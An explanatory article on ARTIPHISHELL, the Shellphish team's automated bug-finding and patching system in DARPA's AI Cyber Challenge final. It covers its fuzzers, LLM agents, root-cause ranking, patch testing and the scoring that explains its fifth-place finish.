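# ARTIPHISHELL: Shellphish's system in the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

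## Who built ARTIPHISHELL, and what did the contest ask of it?

ARTIPHISHELL is a program that finds security flaws in other programs, proves that they are real and writes repairs for them, without human help. Researchers call such a program a cyber reasoning system (CRS). Shellphish, a hacking team of professors and students from UC Santa Barbara, Arizona State University and Purdue University, built it for the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC). From 2023 to 2025, the US defence research agency DARPA ran this contest, which used open-source C and Java code. ARTIPHISHELL came fifth of seven in the final, whose results DARPA announced in August 2025.

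*SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest public account of that final. Members of the winning team wrote most of it, with members of two other finalist teams and the organisers. No one from Shellphish is an author, but the team supplied an internal white paper. According to the study, ARTIPHISHELL had the widest technical coverage of the seven finalist systems, with 53 components that combine language models with program analysis, an older family of rule-based methods for examining software. Shellphish had worked on those older methods for years, so its fifth place raises the question of how useful they still are.

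### Shellphish and Mechanical Phish

Giovanni Vigna, a computer science professor at UC Santa Barbara, founded Shellphish in 2005 to play capture-the-flag with his graduate students at DEF CON, the yearly hacker convention in Las Vegas. In that game, teams break into one another's software while defending their own. The team spread to other universities as students graduated and took posts there. By 2025, according to UC Santa Barbara's *Shellphish Submits ARTIPHISHELL to the Final Round* (2025), the collective had grown to hundreds of people, and Vigna and his colleague Christopher Kruegel still guided it. The group that competed in AIxCC had 25 people, with Wil Gibbs as a co-leader, according to Arizona State University's *From hackademic to funded founder*.

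ARTIPHISHELL was Shellphish's second autonomous system. The first, Mechanical Phish, competed in DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge of 2014 to 2016, a capture-the-flag contest with no human players. Each system received compiled programs without their source code and had to find flaws in them, exploit the copies that rivals were defending, and patch its own. To keep the problem manageable, DARPA wrote an operating system for the contest, DECREE, with no file storage and only seven system calls (the requests a program can make of the operating system).

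Mechanical Phish placed third and won $750,000. Team Shellphish (2017) report in *Cyber Grand Shellphish* that it landed more successful exploits than any other system and was exploited on fewer challenges. They explained that it placed third because "the game strategy is where we lost points".

### Static analysis, fuzzing and symbolic execution

Mechanical Phish relied on angr, an open-source framework for analysing compiled programs that the Santa Barbara group had written. It translates machine code into a simpler form, maps the routes that execution can take through it, and lets researchers combine several kinds of analysis on top. Shoshitaishvili, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *(State of) The Art of War*, present angr and compare the main methods on one short program. The program reads a string and a number from the user, and at three places it may copy data into a 32-byte buffer:

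- If the number equals 0x31337987, the program copies 100 bytes, which overflows the buffer.
- If the number is below 100 and passes two arithmetic tests, the program copies that many bytes. Only 17 passes, so this copy is safe.
- If the first 100 characters of the string contain between 8 and 16 letter Zs, the program copies 20 bytes for each Z, which again overflows.

Static analysis searches code for likely faults without running it. On this program it may well report all three copies, because a tool has to track values in quite some detail to work out that only 17 gets through. It also doesn't produce an input that triggers the fault, so somebody still has to check each warning.

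Fuzzing means running the program on very many generated inputs and keeping those that reach new code or cause a crash. A fuzzer should find the overflow that depends on counting Zs, but the magic number is much harder to find. It has 32 bits, so a random value has a 1 in 2^32 chance of matching, or about one in 4.3 billion. At a thousand runs a second, trying every value once takes about 50 days. Keeping the promising inputs does not help, because every wrong value leads to exactly the same code, no matter how close it is.

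Symbolic execution treats the input as an unknown. It collects the condition for each branch along a path and passes these conditions to a constraint solver, which looks for values that satisfy them. For the magic number, the condition is a single equation, and the solver immediately returns 0x31337987. The method fails on the counting loop. Each of the 100 characters either is or isn't a Z, so the number of paths doubles with each character and reaches 2^100, a problem known as path explosion.

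Driller, the bug-finding tool inside Mechanical Phish, combines fuzzing with symbolic execution and uses each for what it does well. The loop described in *Driller* (Stephens, Grosen and colleagues, 2016) begins with an off-the-shelf fuzzer, American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), which records every jump from one block of code to another. When a long run of mutated inputs has produced no new jump, Driller passes the inputs AFL has kept to angr, which replays each of them with every byte fixed to the value AFL used. Only one path is possible, so the number of paths doesn't explode. At each branch, angr checks whether the side not taken leads to a jump AFL hasn't recorded. If it does, angr lifts the restriction on the bytes, solves for an input that takes the other side, and returns that input to AFL for further mutation. Symbolic execution that follows a real run in this way is called concolic execution.

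Stephens and colleagues crashed 77 of the programs from the Cyber Grand Challenge's qualifying round with Driller, a modest gain over the 68 they crashed with AFL alone. With symbolic execution alone, they crashed 16. Some checks still stopped Driller. For example, if a program checks data against a hash of that data, a solver may get past the check once, but the fuzzer's next change to the data makes the hash wrong again.

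The systems in the 2016 final exploited only 20 of the eighty-odd programs that DARPA had prepared. Shoshitaishvili, Salls and colleagues (2017), in *Rise of the HaCRS*, attribute much of the shortfall to application logic. The systems could not work out what a program was for, so they could not steer it into the states where it failed. When people with no security training supplied inputs to Mechanical Phish, the number of bugs it found in 85 programs rose from 36 to 56. Language models later offered a way to automate some of that help.

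### From custom binaries to real source code

AIxCC dropped the artificial setting, and the scored part of its final drew on 24 real open-source projects, 14 in C and 10 in Java. They ranged from the image-metadata library libexif, at 16,000 lines, to the network analyser Wireshark, at 4.9 million. Contestants had the source code, which Mechanical Phish never had, but they lost the small, simple environment that had made symbolic execution practical. A symbolic execution engine has to model every system call a program makes, and Linux has more than three hundred, compared with seven in DECREE. Zhang and colleagues list concolic fuzzing for only one of the 2025 finalists, which was not ARTIPHISHELL.

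The tasks also changed. In 2016 a system had to take control of a rival's program or read secret data from it. In 2025 a reproducible crash was enough, and the systems did not attack one another. Patching became harder. Mechanical Phish could apply generic defences to a binary, such as encrypting the return addresses that attackers often overwrite, but DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) requires a source-code change that removes the flaw and leaves the software working. It forbids, for example, fixing a double free (a program releasing the same memory twice) by deleting every call that releases memory.

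Language models were the other new element. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI donated credit for their models, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). Teams could build LLM agents, in which a model repeatedly calls tools and reads their results.

Three Arizona State professors, Adam Doupé, Fish Wang and Yan Shoshitaishvili, organise a small business called the Shellphish Support Syndicate. Arizona State University's *Jackpot! ASU hackers win $2M at Vegas AI competition* (2024) describes Shellphish's AIxCC team as part of that business. In March 2024 the team won $1 million to pay for early work on ARTIPHISHELL. That August it was one of seven teams, out of 42, to get through the semifinal, and each of the seven won $2 million.

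### The format of the final

The scored round followed three unscored rehearsals and ran for about 143 hours. Under DARPA's rules, teams lost access to their cloud accounts when the round opened, so nobody could restart a crashed component or correct a setting. Each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of model credit. If a system overspent either budget, its later submissions did not count.

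The final had 53 challenges, but the organisers did not score five that lacked harnesses, the small programs that feed a fuzzer's input to the code under test. Of the remaining 48, 16 were full challenges, in which a flaw could lie anywhere in the code base. The other 32 were delta challenges, in which the system received a code change and had to find flaws that the change had introduced or exposed. An old flaw counted if, for example, the change switched on a setting that made it reachable. The organisers had planted 63 vulnerabilities, 40 in C and 23 in Java. Eight of the delta challenges contained none of these, so systems could find only previously unknown flaws there. By DARPA's count, the seven systems together found 54 of the 63 planted vulnerabilities and patched 43.

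A system could submit four things:

- A proof of vulnerability (PoV) is an input that makes the program fail reproducibly when it goes through a harness.
- A patch is a change to the source code that removes the flaw. It had to stop every PoV that any team or the organisers had for that flaw, and a system could earn patch points without having found a PoV itself.
- A SARIF verdict is a judgment on a static analyser's warning, which the organisers sent out in a standard format called SARIF. They issued 13 of these reports, eight valid and five invalid.
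- A bundle links the PoV, patch and SARIF report that belong to the same vulnerability.

### How the points worked

Speed counted. A PoV was worth 2 points at the start of a challenge and 1 at its deadline, a patch 6 falling to 3, and a correct SARIF verdict 1 falling to 0.5, with the clock for a verdict starting when the report went out. The decline was linear: each value was multiplied by

τ = 0.5 + (time remaining) / (2 × total time).

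A correct bundle added half the combined value of its PoV and patch, plus up to 3 points for linking the right SARIF report. The maximum was therefore ½ × (2 + 6) + 3 = 7. A wrong bundle lost points. Zhang and colleagues give the range as −7 to 7, but under the formula in DARPA's guide, a wrong pairing also cancels the SARIF bonus, which would limit the loss to 4.

Most of the points depended on repairing flaws. A system that found a flaw immediately and did nothing more earned 2 points. If it also patched the flaw immediately and bundled the two correctly, it earned 2 points for the flaw, 6 for the patch and 4 for the bundle, or 12 in total.

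The last element was an accuracy multiplier on the total for each challenge:

AM = 1 − (1 − r)^4,

where r is the share of submissions that were accurate. With r = 0.9 the multiplier is 1 − 0.1^4 = 0.9999, and the penalty all but vanishes. With r = 0.5 it is 1 − 0.5^4 = 0.9375, so a system that was wrong half the time gave up only about 6 per cent of its points. Team Atlanta, the winners, worked out a case from the scoreboard: the third-placed team, Theori, had an accuracy of 44.4 per cent and a multiplier of 0.9044.

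PoVs that did not reproduce, patches that failed to build or fixed nothing, and wrong SARIF verdicts all counted as inaccurate. A redundant patch also counted as inaccurate, but a second PoV for the same flaw did not. Only the last PoV sent for a flaw scored, however, so a late repeat replaced the first one's value with a smaller one. A system could therefore submit each crash that looked new immediately, with little risk if it was a repeat, but with patches it had to choose between submitting early and waiting to see which crashes shared a cause. The scoring favoured submitting early. One redundant patch beside four accurate submissions makes r = 0.8 and takes 0.16 per cent off the challenge's total, whereas holding back a good patch for a tenth of the challenge window takes 5 percentage points off that patch's value.

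## How does ARTIPHISHELL find vulnerabilities?

ARTIPHISHELL searches for flaws with fuzzers and LLM agents at the same time. The fuzzers run the target program on generated inputs, while the agents read the source code, pick out suspicious places and write inputs aimed at them. Five of the seven finalists combined the two approaches, and Zhang and colleagues judge that ARTIPHISHELL and the winning system, Atlantis, explored them most fully. Their description covers the functions active in the submitted code, which Shellphish has released through AIxCC's *Open Source Archive*.

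### The orchestration platform

A challenge begins when the organisers' server automatically sends the system a message. The system receives the source code, the harnesses and, for a delta challenge, the code change to examine. The projects follow the layout of OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source software, so most compile in a similar way.

ARTIPHISHELL then has to build the program, prepare the fuzzers, run static analysers and start the agents, and many of these jobs need the results of others. Shellphish wrote its own platform, which launches each of the 53 components when there is work for it and passes data between them. The team also wrote its own library for running language models, whereas four of its rivals used existing frameworks.

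Launching components on demand suited the contest because the workloads were uneven. The video decoder dav1d came with one harness, while the network library nDPI came with 55, and the organisers released all of a phase's challenges at once. A fixed set of programs running all the time would have left some machines idle and others overloaded.

Sources differ on how many parts the system has. UC Santa Barbara reported in June 2025 that it had more than 60 AI agents, and the ACTION AI Institute, a federally funded research centre that Vigna directs, gives the same figure. Zhang and colleagues counted components, which is probably why their figure is lower. A component can run several agents or, like a fuzzer, none.

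### Preparing the fuzzers

A fuzzer makes new inputs by altering old ones, so it needs some to start with. Before the final, Shellphish collected sample inputs, called seeds, from GitHub and from ClusterFuzz, Google's system for running fuzzers at scale. Images are of little use to a harness that takes XML, so ARTIPHISHELL matches seeds to harnesses by name and by input format, which a language model infers.

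A model also writes new seeds for each challenge, both when fuzzing begins and when the fuzzers keep failing a check and never run the code behind it. In the second case, the model picks which check to work on. The model writes a Python script that produces the input, instead of writing the input directly. This helps with formats that contain compressed data or a checksum, which the script can calculate exactly but a model working byte by byte would often get wrong.

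For C programs, ARTIPHISHELL runs the standard OSS-Fuzz fuzzers alongside AFL++, a successor to the AFL fuzzer that Driller used. The fuzzers alter inputs in different ways and share the useful ones, so an input that gets one fuzzer past a check becomes a starting point for the rest. Shellphish added no extra fuzzer for Java.

The fuzzers also receive dictionaries, which are lists of values worth inserting into an input. AFL++ can collect these while compiling a program by noting the constants that the code compares data against. ARTIPHISHELL gathers more with CodeQL, a static analysis tool that turns source code into a queryable database. The magic number in the example program from *(State of) The Art of War* appears in the source code, so it can go in a dictionary, and a fuzzer can then soon insert it in the right place. Neither method needs a language model. Of the four finalists that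 built dictionaries, only Atlantis used a language model to build them.

Shellphish also changed the Java sanitizers. A sanitizer makes a program fail visibly when something goes wrong inside it. In C, the usual sanitizer stops the program when it reads or writes outside its reserved memory. Java prevents most such errors, and many of its vulnerabilities come from passing untrusted data to a powerful function, such as one that runs system commands. Java sanitizers therefore watch these functions and report a fault if the data passed to them meets certain conditions.

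These conditions can be hard to meet by chance. ARTIPHISHELL loosens them, which Zhang and colleagues say gives the fuzzers stronger guidance towards a valid PoV. An input can then count as progress if it gets data to the dangerous function in nearly the right form. Such an input is still only a lead, because a PoV has to work on the organisers' version of the program.

### Grammar Guy

Random changes work poorly on inputs with a strict structure. If a fuzzer deletes one bracket from a file, the program may reject the file before running any interesting code. To avoid this, a component called Grammar Guy has a language model write a grammar, a set of rules for building valid inputs. The rules are in the format of Nautilus, a research fuzzer that builds each input as a tree and changes it by replacing whole branches, so the result still follows the rules.

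Grammar Guy works in a loop. The model writes a grammar, and the system generates inputs from it and runs them. A coverage report then shows which code the inputs did not reach, and the model revises the grammar to reach more of that code.

An invented example shows how this works. Suppose a C program reads stock lists, and a simple list looks like this:

```
STOCK
item bolt 12
item nut 40
END
```

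From the harness and a few functions, the model writes a first grammar:

```
FILE   → "STOCK\n" LINES "END\n"
LINES  → LINE  |  LINE LINES
LINE   → "item " NAME " " NUMBER "\n"
NAME   → "bolt"  |  "nut"
NUMBER → "0"  |  "12"  |  "99999"
```

The rule for LINES refers to itself, so a list can be any length. Every file that these rules generate is valid, but the coverage report shows that a function named `read_box` has never run. The model reads that function and finds that a line starting with "box" opens a nested list, which continues until a line with the word "close". It adds a second form of LINE:

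```
LINE   → "box " NAME "\n" LINES "close\n"
```

A box contains LINES, and any of those lines can be another box, so this rule produces boxes nested to any depth. The next report shows that `read_box` now runs, except for a branch that handles quoted names. The model adds quoted names, and the loop continues.

A dictionary would have supplied the words "box" and "close", but the fuzzer would still have had to put them in matching positions, with valid lines between them. The grammar guarantees that arrangement. However, many parsers fail on slightly malformed files, which a correct grammar never produces. Ordinary fuzzers are still useful because they can take the generated files as seeds and damage them.

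Two other finalists had models describe input formats. Atlantis used a notation of its own called Testlang, and Theori's system wrote decoders in Python.

### Annotations that expose a program's state

Even with valid inputs, a fuzzer can stop making progress because its coverage feedback records which code has run, but not the values the code handled. For example, suppose a program moves a player through a maze, one square for each letter of the input. Within a few attempts, the fuzzer has run the code for all four directions. After that, even an input that brings the player within one step of the goal adds no new coverage, so the fuzzer discards it.

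IJON, a tool that Cornelius Aschermann and colleagues published in 2020, lets a person add a line of source code that sends chosen values to the fuzzer. In the maze, the line sends the player's coordinates. Every newly visited square counts as a discovery, so the fuzzer keeps the input that got there and builds on it. With such annotations, the researchers found ten vulnerabilities that other leading tools had missed in programs from the Cyber Grand Challenge.

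Choosing the values requires someone to understand the program well, which had limited the method to small studies. ARTIPHISHELL was the only finalist to use a language model to choose them.

Vadayath, Wang and colleagues later tested the idea by itself in *AIJon* (2026). Almost all of them work at Arizona State, and Gibbs, Doupé, Fish Wang and Shoshitaishvili belong to Shellphish. In their system, one model reads a function and proposes annotations, and a second model criticises them. The system then removes any annotation that calls a function, since the call could change how the program behaves, and compiles the result. If compilation fails, a model gets the error message and tries again, up to ten times.

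The first test compared a model's annotations with those from the IJON paper on the video game *Super Mario Bros.*, where the fuzzer's goal was to finish levels. With either set, the fuzzer finished the same 18 of 28 levels and took about equally long on average.

On real software the annotations helped much less. Magma is a benchmark of nine open-source projects into which researchers have put known bugs. Vadayath and colleagues chose the 72 bugs whose location plain AFL++ could reach within a day, and annotated the functions that contained them. They compared two plain copies of AFL++ with a pair in which one copy used the annotations. The plain pair triggered 38 of the bugs and the annotated pair 34, of which it triggered 16 sooner than the plain pair and 18 later.

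The model's annotations were probably not the problem, because annotations that the researchers wrote by hand triggered 37 bugs. The problem was how the fuzzer divided its time. Each annotation creates new states to explore, and every input the fuzzer keeps for one part of the program leaves less time for the others. With the handwritten annotations, the fuzzer reached one bug in the image library LibTIFF about 4 million times before triggering it. By the end of the day it had reached the same place almost 64 million times, mostly after it had already triggered the bug. In the XML library libxml2, plain AFL++ reached another bug almost 7 million times and triggered it, while the annotated version reached it only about 400,000 times and missed it.

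Some annotations also reported values that hardly changed. For one bug in the database SQLite, 2,978 of the 2,995 saved inputs that reached the annotated line gave the same value, which provided no useful information to the fuzzer.

These experiments make it less likely that annotations contributed much to ARTIPHISHELL in the final, though they do not measure that contribution. Vadayath and colleagues knew where the bugs were and annotated exactly those functions. In a full challenge, ARTIPHISHELL had to guess which functions to annotate, and annotating the wrong one uses up fuzzing time with no chance of finding a bug.

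### Ranking suspicious code

Even a large budget would not pay for a model to study every function of a program like Wireshark in depth, so ARTIPHISHELL uses several sources to find places for its agents to look. CodeQL can follow data through a program, for example from a file header to the size of a memory copy. Semgrep, another static analyser, mainly matches patterns in the code, such as a call to a function that has often been misused. Language models also read the code and flag places that look wrong.

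The remaining source is an entropy measure, which Zhang and colleagues list but do not define. In software research, entropy usually means how unpredictable a piece of code is to a statistical model. Unpredictable code is more likely to contain mistakes, though plenty of it is correct.

All of these sources raise false alarms, so ARTIPHISHELL combines them in a weighted vote. Suppose, with invented weights, that a warning from CodeQL counts for 3, one from a language model for 2, and one from Semgrep or the entropy measure for 1. A function that both CodeQL and a model flag scores 5 and ranks above one that only Semgrep flags. The vote works best when the sources make different mistakes, because they then rarely flag the same harmless function. However, a flaw that only one source can detect may rank low.

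Lacrosse, which came last in the final, also ranked candidates by weighted vote, but all the votes came from language models. Theori's system prompted a model for a confidence rating on each candidate.

The type of challenge also affected the search. For delta challenges, teams limited the search to the changed code and anything related to it. When a SARIF report arrived, they could treat it as a candidate vulnerability that someone else had already found.

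### From a suspicion to a PoV

ARTIPHISHELL divides the work on a candidate between two agents. One writes an input that makes the program run the suspicious code, and the other turns that input into one that triggers the fault. Both write Python scripts, run them and use the results to try again. They can consult the source code, the chain of function calls that leads to the target, coverage data, logs and a debugger. They also get guidance based on the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of types of software flaw.

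Suppose that `read_box` in the invented stock program copies a box's name into a 16-byte space without checking the name's length. After the vote ranks this function near the top, the first agent writes a script that produces a file that lists one box, named "bolt". Coverage shows that the copy ran, but nothing failed because the name fits. The second agent starts from that file and makes the name longer than 16 bytes. The sanitizer detects the overflow and stops the program, so the new file is a PoV.

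Dividing the task makes a failure easier to interpret. If the program never reaches the copy, the agents need a different route to it. If it reaches the copy without triggering the fault, they can keep the route and concentrate on the conditions that cause the fault.

The agents and the fuzzers also exchange inputs. The agents' unsuccessful attempts go to the fuzzers, because an input that reaches the right code may need only a small change, and fuzzers can try thousands of small changes with little computation. For example, a fuzzer could fix a file whose box name is too short, since fuzzers routinely lengthen parts of their inputs. The fuzzers supply coverage data and any inputs that have reached suspicious code without causing a failure, and the second agent can start from those inputs. Atlantis and Theori's system were the only other systems that passed data both ways.

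This mixing makes it hard to tell which component found a bug. A single PoV might begin as a seed from GitHub, pass through AFL++ and end with an agent. The competition logs are also incomplete, and Zhang and colleagues did not try to measure what each technique contributed.

Before submitting a PoV, ARTIPHISHELL checks whether it already has one for the same flaw. It uses ClusterFuzz's method, which compares the type of crash and the functions running when it happened. It submits new PoVs to the organisers immediately.

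Grouping crashes by function can merge separate flaws. The organisers planted five overflows in one function of the proxy program shadowsocks-libev, and the crashes differed only in their line numbers. Zhang and colleagues found that grouping by function was too coarse to tell them apart.

### What remained of symbolic execution

Atlantis was the only finalist with concolic execution. For C, it used an engine based on SymCC, which compiles the symbolic calculations into the program and so runs much faster than an interpreter. For Java, Team Atlanta wrote an engine from scratch. According to *ATLANTIS* (2025), the team's own account, its developers used language models to write symbolic versions of functions, one of the most laborious parts of building such an engine.

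ARTIPHISHELL had no such engine. It used a language model to get its fuzzer past obstacles, as Driller had used angr. A model can work with an entire file format or a long chain of function calls, which would give a solver far too many paths to explore. But a model can be wrong, unlike a solver, whose answer always satisfies the equations it was given. ARTIPHISHELL therefore had to run each of the model's inputs to find out whether it worked.

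No public account documents any use of angr in ARTIPHISHELL. Zhang and colleagues do not list it among the main tools behind each system's search and repair. UC Santa Barbara and the ACTION AI Institute do not mention it, and neither do the show notes for CTF Radiooo's *Shellphish's final AIxCC Submission with clasm and honululu* (2025), an interview with two team members. Zhang and colleagues cover only functions that were active in the final, so some unused code could still depend on angr. But angr is a tool for compiled programs, so it was less necessary in a contest that supplied the source code.

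## How does it repair bugs, and why did it finish fifth?

ARTIPHISHELL starts work on a patch only once it has a PoV for the flaw, although the contest allowed patches without one and three other finalists wrote them. It looks for the mistake behind the crash, generates several patches, tests them and decides which to submit. The description of these steps comes from Zhang and colleagues unless another source is named.

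### Finding the root cause

A program often crashes some distance from the mistake that caused it. Suppose the invented stock program releases a box's memory when it reads the word "close", but keeps a pointer to that memory and crashes later when it prints a total. A patch that made the printing function skip the box would stop this crash, but any other function that used the pointer would still fail. A proper repair has to change the code that releases the memory.

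ARTIPHISHELL looks for the root cause of a crash in two ways. An LLM agent investigates the crash, and a separate component ranks likely causes by weighted vote, without a language model. The votes come from static analysers, from the stack trace (the chain of function calls in progress at the crash) and from statistics on many runs. The statistics follow AURORA, a method that Tim Blazytko and colleagues published in 2020. It compares inputs that crash a program with similar inputs that don't, and looks for conditions that separate the two groups. Four finalists had an agent for finding root causes, but only ARTIPHISHELL added a ranking of this kind.

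Nobody has measured how much the ranking helped in the final, but a later system with a similar design gives some indication. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Wang, Basque and colleagues, 2026) presents Kumushi, a patching agent for C and C++. Most of the team works at Arizona State, and its members include Doupé, Fish Wang and Shoshitaishvili. Kumushi spends up to 12 hours fuzzing around the original crash to find other inputs that crash the program. It records every function that runs on these inputs, uses CodeQL to add related functions, and passes the 20 most suspicious to an LLM agent.

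To rank the functions, Kumushi sorts the evidence into families, so that several clues about the same event don't count as independent. Each family gives a function a score s_f between 0 and 1, and the total is

s = 1 − ∏(1 − s_f).

For example, a function might score 0.85 because it was in progress when the program crashed, and 0.95 because it helped allocate and release the memory involved. Its total is 1 − (0.15 × 0.05) = 0.9925. No amount of evidence about the memory alone can raise a function above 0.95 here, so the ranking favours functions implicated by more than one kind of evidence.

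Wang and colleagues compared Kumushi with Codex, OpenAI's general coding agent, on 178 known vulnerabilities, using the same language model for both. Kumushi produced 152 patches that passed the project's tests and survived 12 hours of fuzzing, and Codex produced 153. Both tools succeeded on 144 bugs. Graduate students with experience in security research compared the two patches for each of these bugs without knowing which tool had written which. They preferred Kumushi's patch for 68 bugs and Codex's for 39, and rated the rest as equal. However, Kumushi also had written guidelines on what makes a good fix, which Codex did not, so the ranking may not be the only reason for the preference. Kumushi cost $4.02 per bug on average, against $0.86 for Codex.

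These results suggest that root-cause ranking can improve patches without increasing the number that pass automated checks, but in AIxCC, the number that passed mattered more.

### Two patchers

ARTIPHISHELL has two ways of writing a patch. One is fully agentic, with language models that can search the code, run a debugger and learn from failed attempts. The other uses program analysis to gather the relevant code, then asks a model for a small change in a single call. An agent can explore when the cause of a bug is unclear, while a single call is quick and cheap. ARTIPHISHELL collects candidates from both patchers and chooses among them later, whereas Atlantis stopped as soon as any of its patching agents produced a valid patch.

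Shellphish has released one patcher from the system, PatcherY, separately. The documentation in Shellphish's *PatcherY* (2025) presents it as the successor to Patcherex, the angr project's tool for patching compiled programs, but PatcherY works on source code. A log from June 2024, two months before the semifinal, shows it repairing networking code from the Linux kernel. The model received a long prompt and proposed a patch 17 seconds later. The patch checks the length of an encryption key before the program copies it. If the key is too long, the patched code releases the memory set aside for it and stops. PatcherY then compiled the result and began its other checks. PatcherY looks like the single-call patcher, though the version in the final may have differed.

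### Testing the patches

A candidate patch has to compile, pass the project's tests and stop up to 20 PoVs for the flaw. A language model also judges whether the patch is superficial, easy to bypass or likely to have side effects. Because compiling can be slow (Wireshark took about eight minutes), ARTIPHISHELL reuses what it can from earlier builds.

It then fuzzes the patched program for five minutes. Suppose a patch for the 16-byte overflow in `read_box` rejects only names longer than 20 bytes. If all the PoVs use 40-byte names, the patch stops them all, but a fuzzer could soon try an 18-byte name and crash the program again. FuzzingBrain, which came fourth, was the only other finalist that fuzzed its patches. It fuzzed them for 25 seconds, and only if they were written without a PoV.

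### Choosing what to submit

ARTIPHISHELL looks for the smallest set of patches that stops all the PoVs it has. Suppose one patch stops PoVs A and B, another stops B and C, and a third stops all three. The system needs only the third. If it had already submitted the first patch, the third might count as redundant, because both repair the same flaw.

ARTIPHISHELL recalculates its minimal set over all its PoVs whenever a new PoV arrives, and waits at least 60 minutes before submitting so that more can come in. The other three finalists that calculated a minimal set submitted their patches immediately afterwards. Under the contest's scoring, a patch lost 3 of its 6 points over a challenge, so waiting an hour reduced its score by 3/T points in a challenge lasting T hours. That is half a point in a six-hour challenge and an eighth of a point in a 24-hour one.

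ARTIPHISHELL handled the static analysers' warnings more simply. A language model classified each SARIF report as valid or invalid, and the system submitted that classification, which was correct for 9 of the 13 reports. Systems that waited for a matching PoV could confirm valid reports but could not reject invalid ones, so they answered fewer.

### The score

ARTIPHISHELL finished with 135.9 points. Buttercup, from the security company Trail of Bits, came second with 219.4, and FuzzingBrain scored 153.7. The table shows each system's points after the accuracy penalty and how far ARTIPHISHELL was behind in each category. A minus sign means it was ahead.

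| | ARTIPHISHELL | Buttercup | Gap to Buttercup | FuzzingBrain | Gap to FuzzingBrain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| PoVs | 47.8 | 52.4 | 4.6 | 52.3 | 4.5 |
| Patches | 54.3 | 100.9 | 46.6 | 68.8 | 14.5 |
| SARIF | 8.5 | 1.0 | −7.5 | 6.2 | −2.3 |
| Bundles | 25.3 | 65.1 | 39.8 | 26.4 | 1.1 |
| Total | 135.9 | 219.4 | 83.5 | 153.7 | 17.8 |

ARTIPHISHELL had the highest share of correct submissions of any team, 94.83 per cent, according to DARPA's Andrew Carney in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*. It also had the smallest accuracy penalty, 0.1 points. All 11 of its counted patches were correct. Zhang and colleagues think this probably reflects the strict checks and the particular challenges it patched, and they do not take it as proof that the system had solved the problem of incorrect patches that pass tests.

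### Too few patches

ARTIPHISHELL found flaws about as well as the systems ranked just above it. Excluding duplicates, 28 of its 31 PoVs were correct, and Buttercup and FuzzingBrain also had 28 each. ARTIPHISHELL's PoVs earned less because they arrived later, averaging 1.7 points each against 1.9 for Buttercup's. Some may have been late repeats.

The difference came in patching, where Trail of Bits (2025) reports 19 successes for Buttercup, eight more than ARTIPHISHELL had. Each missing patch lost a team the points for the patch itself and for bundling it with a PoV. ARTIPHISHELL averaged 4.9 points per patch and 3.6 per bundle. At that rate, each additional bundled patch would have added about 8.5 points, and three would have put it in fourth place.

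ARTIPHISHELL had 11 correct patches but only seven bundles, all of them correct, so some successful patches went unbundled. This may be because some patches repaired flaws for which it had no PoV. That happened to three finalists in shadowsocks-libev, where a patch written for one of five overflows could repair the others. None of the seven bundles included a SARIF report, so ARTIPHISHELL also missed the bonus for linking one.

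ARTIPHISHELL had a PoV but no successful patch for at least 17 flaws, so the rule against patching without a PoV was probably not the main problem. For each one, either the patchers failed, the checks rejected their patches, or a fault stopped the process before submission. Zhang and colleagues do not say how many flaws were lost at each step.

### Did caution cost it fourth place?

The 60-minute wait alone cannot explain the gap to FuzzingBrain. If all 11 patches had arrived the moment their challenges opened, which no system could manage, they would have earned 66 points instead of 54.3. The seven bundles would have gained at most another 2.7. The total gain of 14.4 points would still have been less than the 17.8 ARTIPHISHELL needed to close the gap. The wait could have lost it more points only if it made some finished patches miss their deadlines.

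Strict testing might have lost ARTIPHISHELL more points than it saved, if it rejected good patches. Even if half of the system's submissions on every challenge had been wrong, the accuracy multiplier would have reduced its score by only about 8.5 points, roughly what one extra bundled patch would have earned.

FuzzingBrain was less cautious about submitting patches. Only 14 of its 60 counted patches were correct, and its accuracy penalty was 13.5 points, yet it still earned more from patches than ARTIPHISHELL did. But looser checks would have helped ARTIPHISHELL only if it had rejected enough good patches, and there are no published figures on what it rejected.

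### Weak results in Java

ARTIPHISHELL finished 17.8 points behind FuzzingBrain, and 15.2 of those points came from Java, where it scored 38.3 to FuzzingBrain's 53.5. Its Java PoVs earned 16.5 points, less than those of any other team except Lacrosse. On C the two teams were close, with 97.6 points for ARTIPHISHELL and 100.2 for FuzzingBrain. ARTIPHISHELL finished 83.5 points behind Buttercup, and 58 of those points came from C. Its C PoVs earned slightly more than Buttercup's, but its C patches and bundles earned less.

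Zhang and colleagues regard the Java scores as a better guide to ability than the C scores, because all but one of the planted Java flaws came up in the first two of the seven phases, when most systems were still working. But ARTIPHISHELL had fewer tools for Java, since Shellphish had added a second fuzzer only for C. One of its Java improvements, a set of loosened sanitizers, may also have had no effect on PDFBox, a document library that contained 9 of the 23 planted Java flaws. PDFBox came with its own copy of the Java fuzzer Jazzer, which replaced any copy a contestant had installed. If the loosened sanitizers were part of ARTIPHISHELL's copy, it would have lost them there.

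### Faults and the model budget

According to Zhang and colleagues, reliability problems limited how much ARTIPHISHELL's wide range of techniques contributed to its score. They cite Shellphish's August 2025 account, *Shellphish x AIxCC Post-Mortem*, and mention among the faults a misconfigured language model budget, which the team could not correct during the round.

ARTIPHISHELL spent about $2,900 (6 per cent) of its $50,000 in model credit and $54,900 (65 per cent) of its $85,000 for computing. It spent about $60 on models for each scored challenge. Most of the model spending went to Anthropic, whose Claude Sonnet 4 was the model ARTIPHISHELL used most. Buttercup spent $21,100 on models and $18,500 on computing.

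Trail of Bits, a rival, had expected Shellphish to use its credit differently. The day before DARPA announced the results, it wrote in *AIxCC finals* (2025) that Grammar Guy, which writes grammars for the fuzzers, used a sizeable part of the team's model budget. Grammar Guy may have accounted for a large share of what ARTIPHISHELL spent, but the amount was still small.

The budget fault may explain the low spending, but this is an inference. Submissions made after overspending did not count, so teams had good reason to set their own spending limits, and a limit set too low would leave most of the credit unused. However, a component that crashes also stops calling models, and a system that relies heavily on fuzzing may need fewer calls. The sixth-placed system, BugBuster, concentrated on fuzzing and spent only $1,100 on models.

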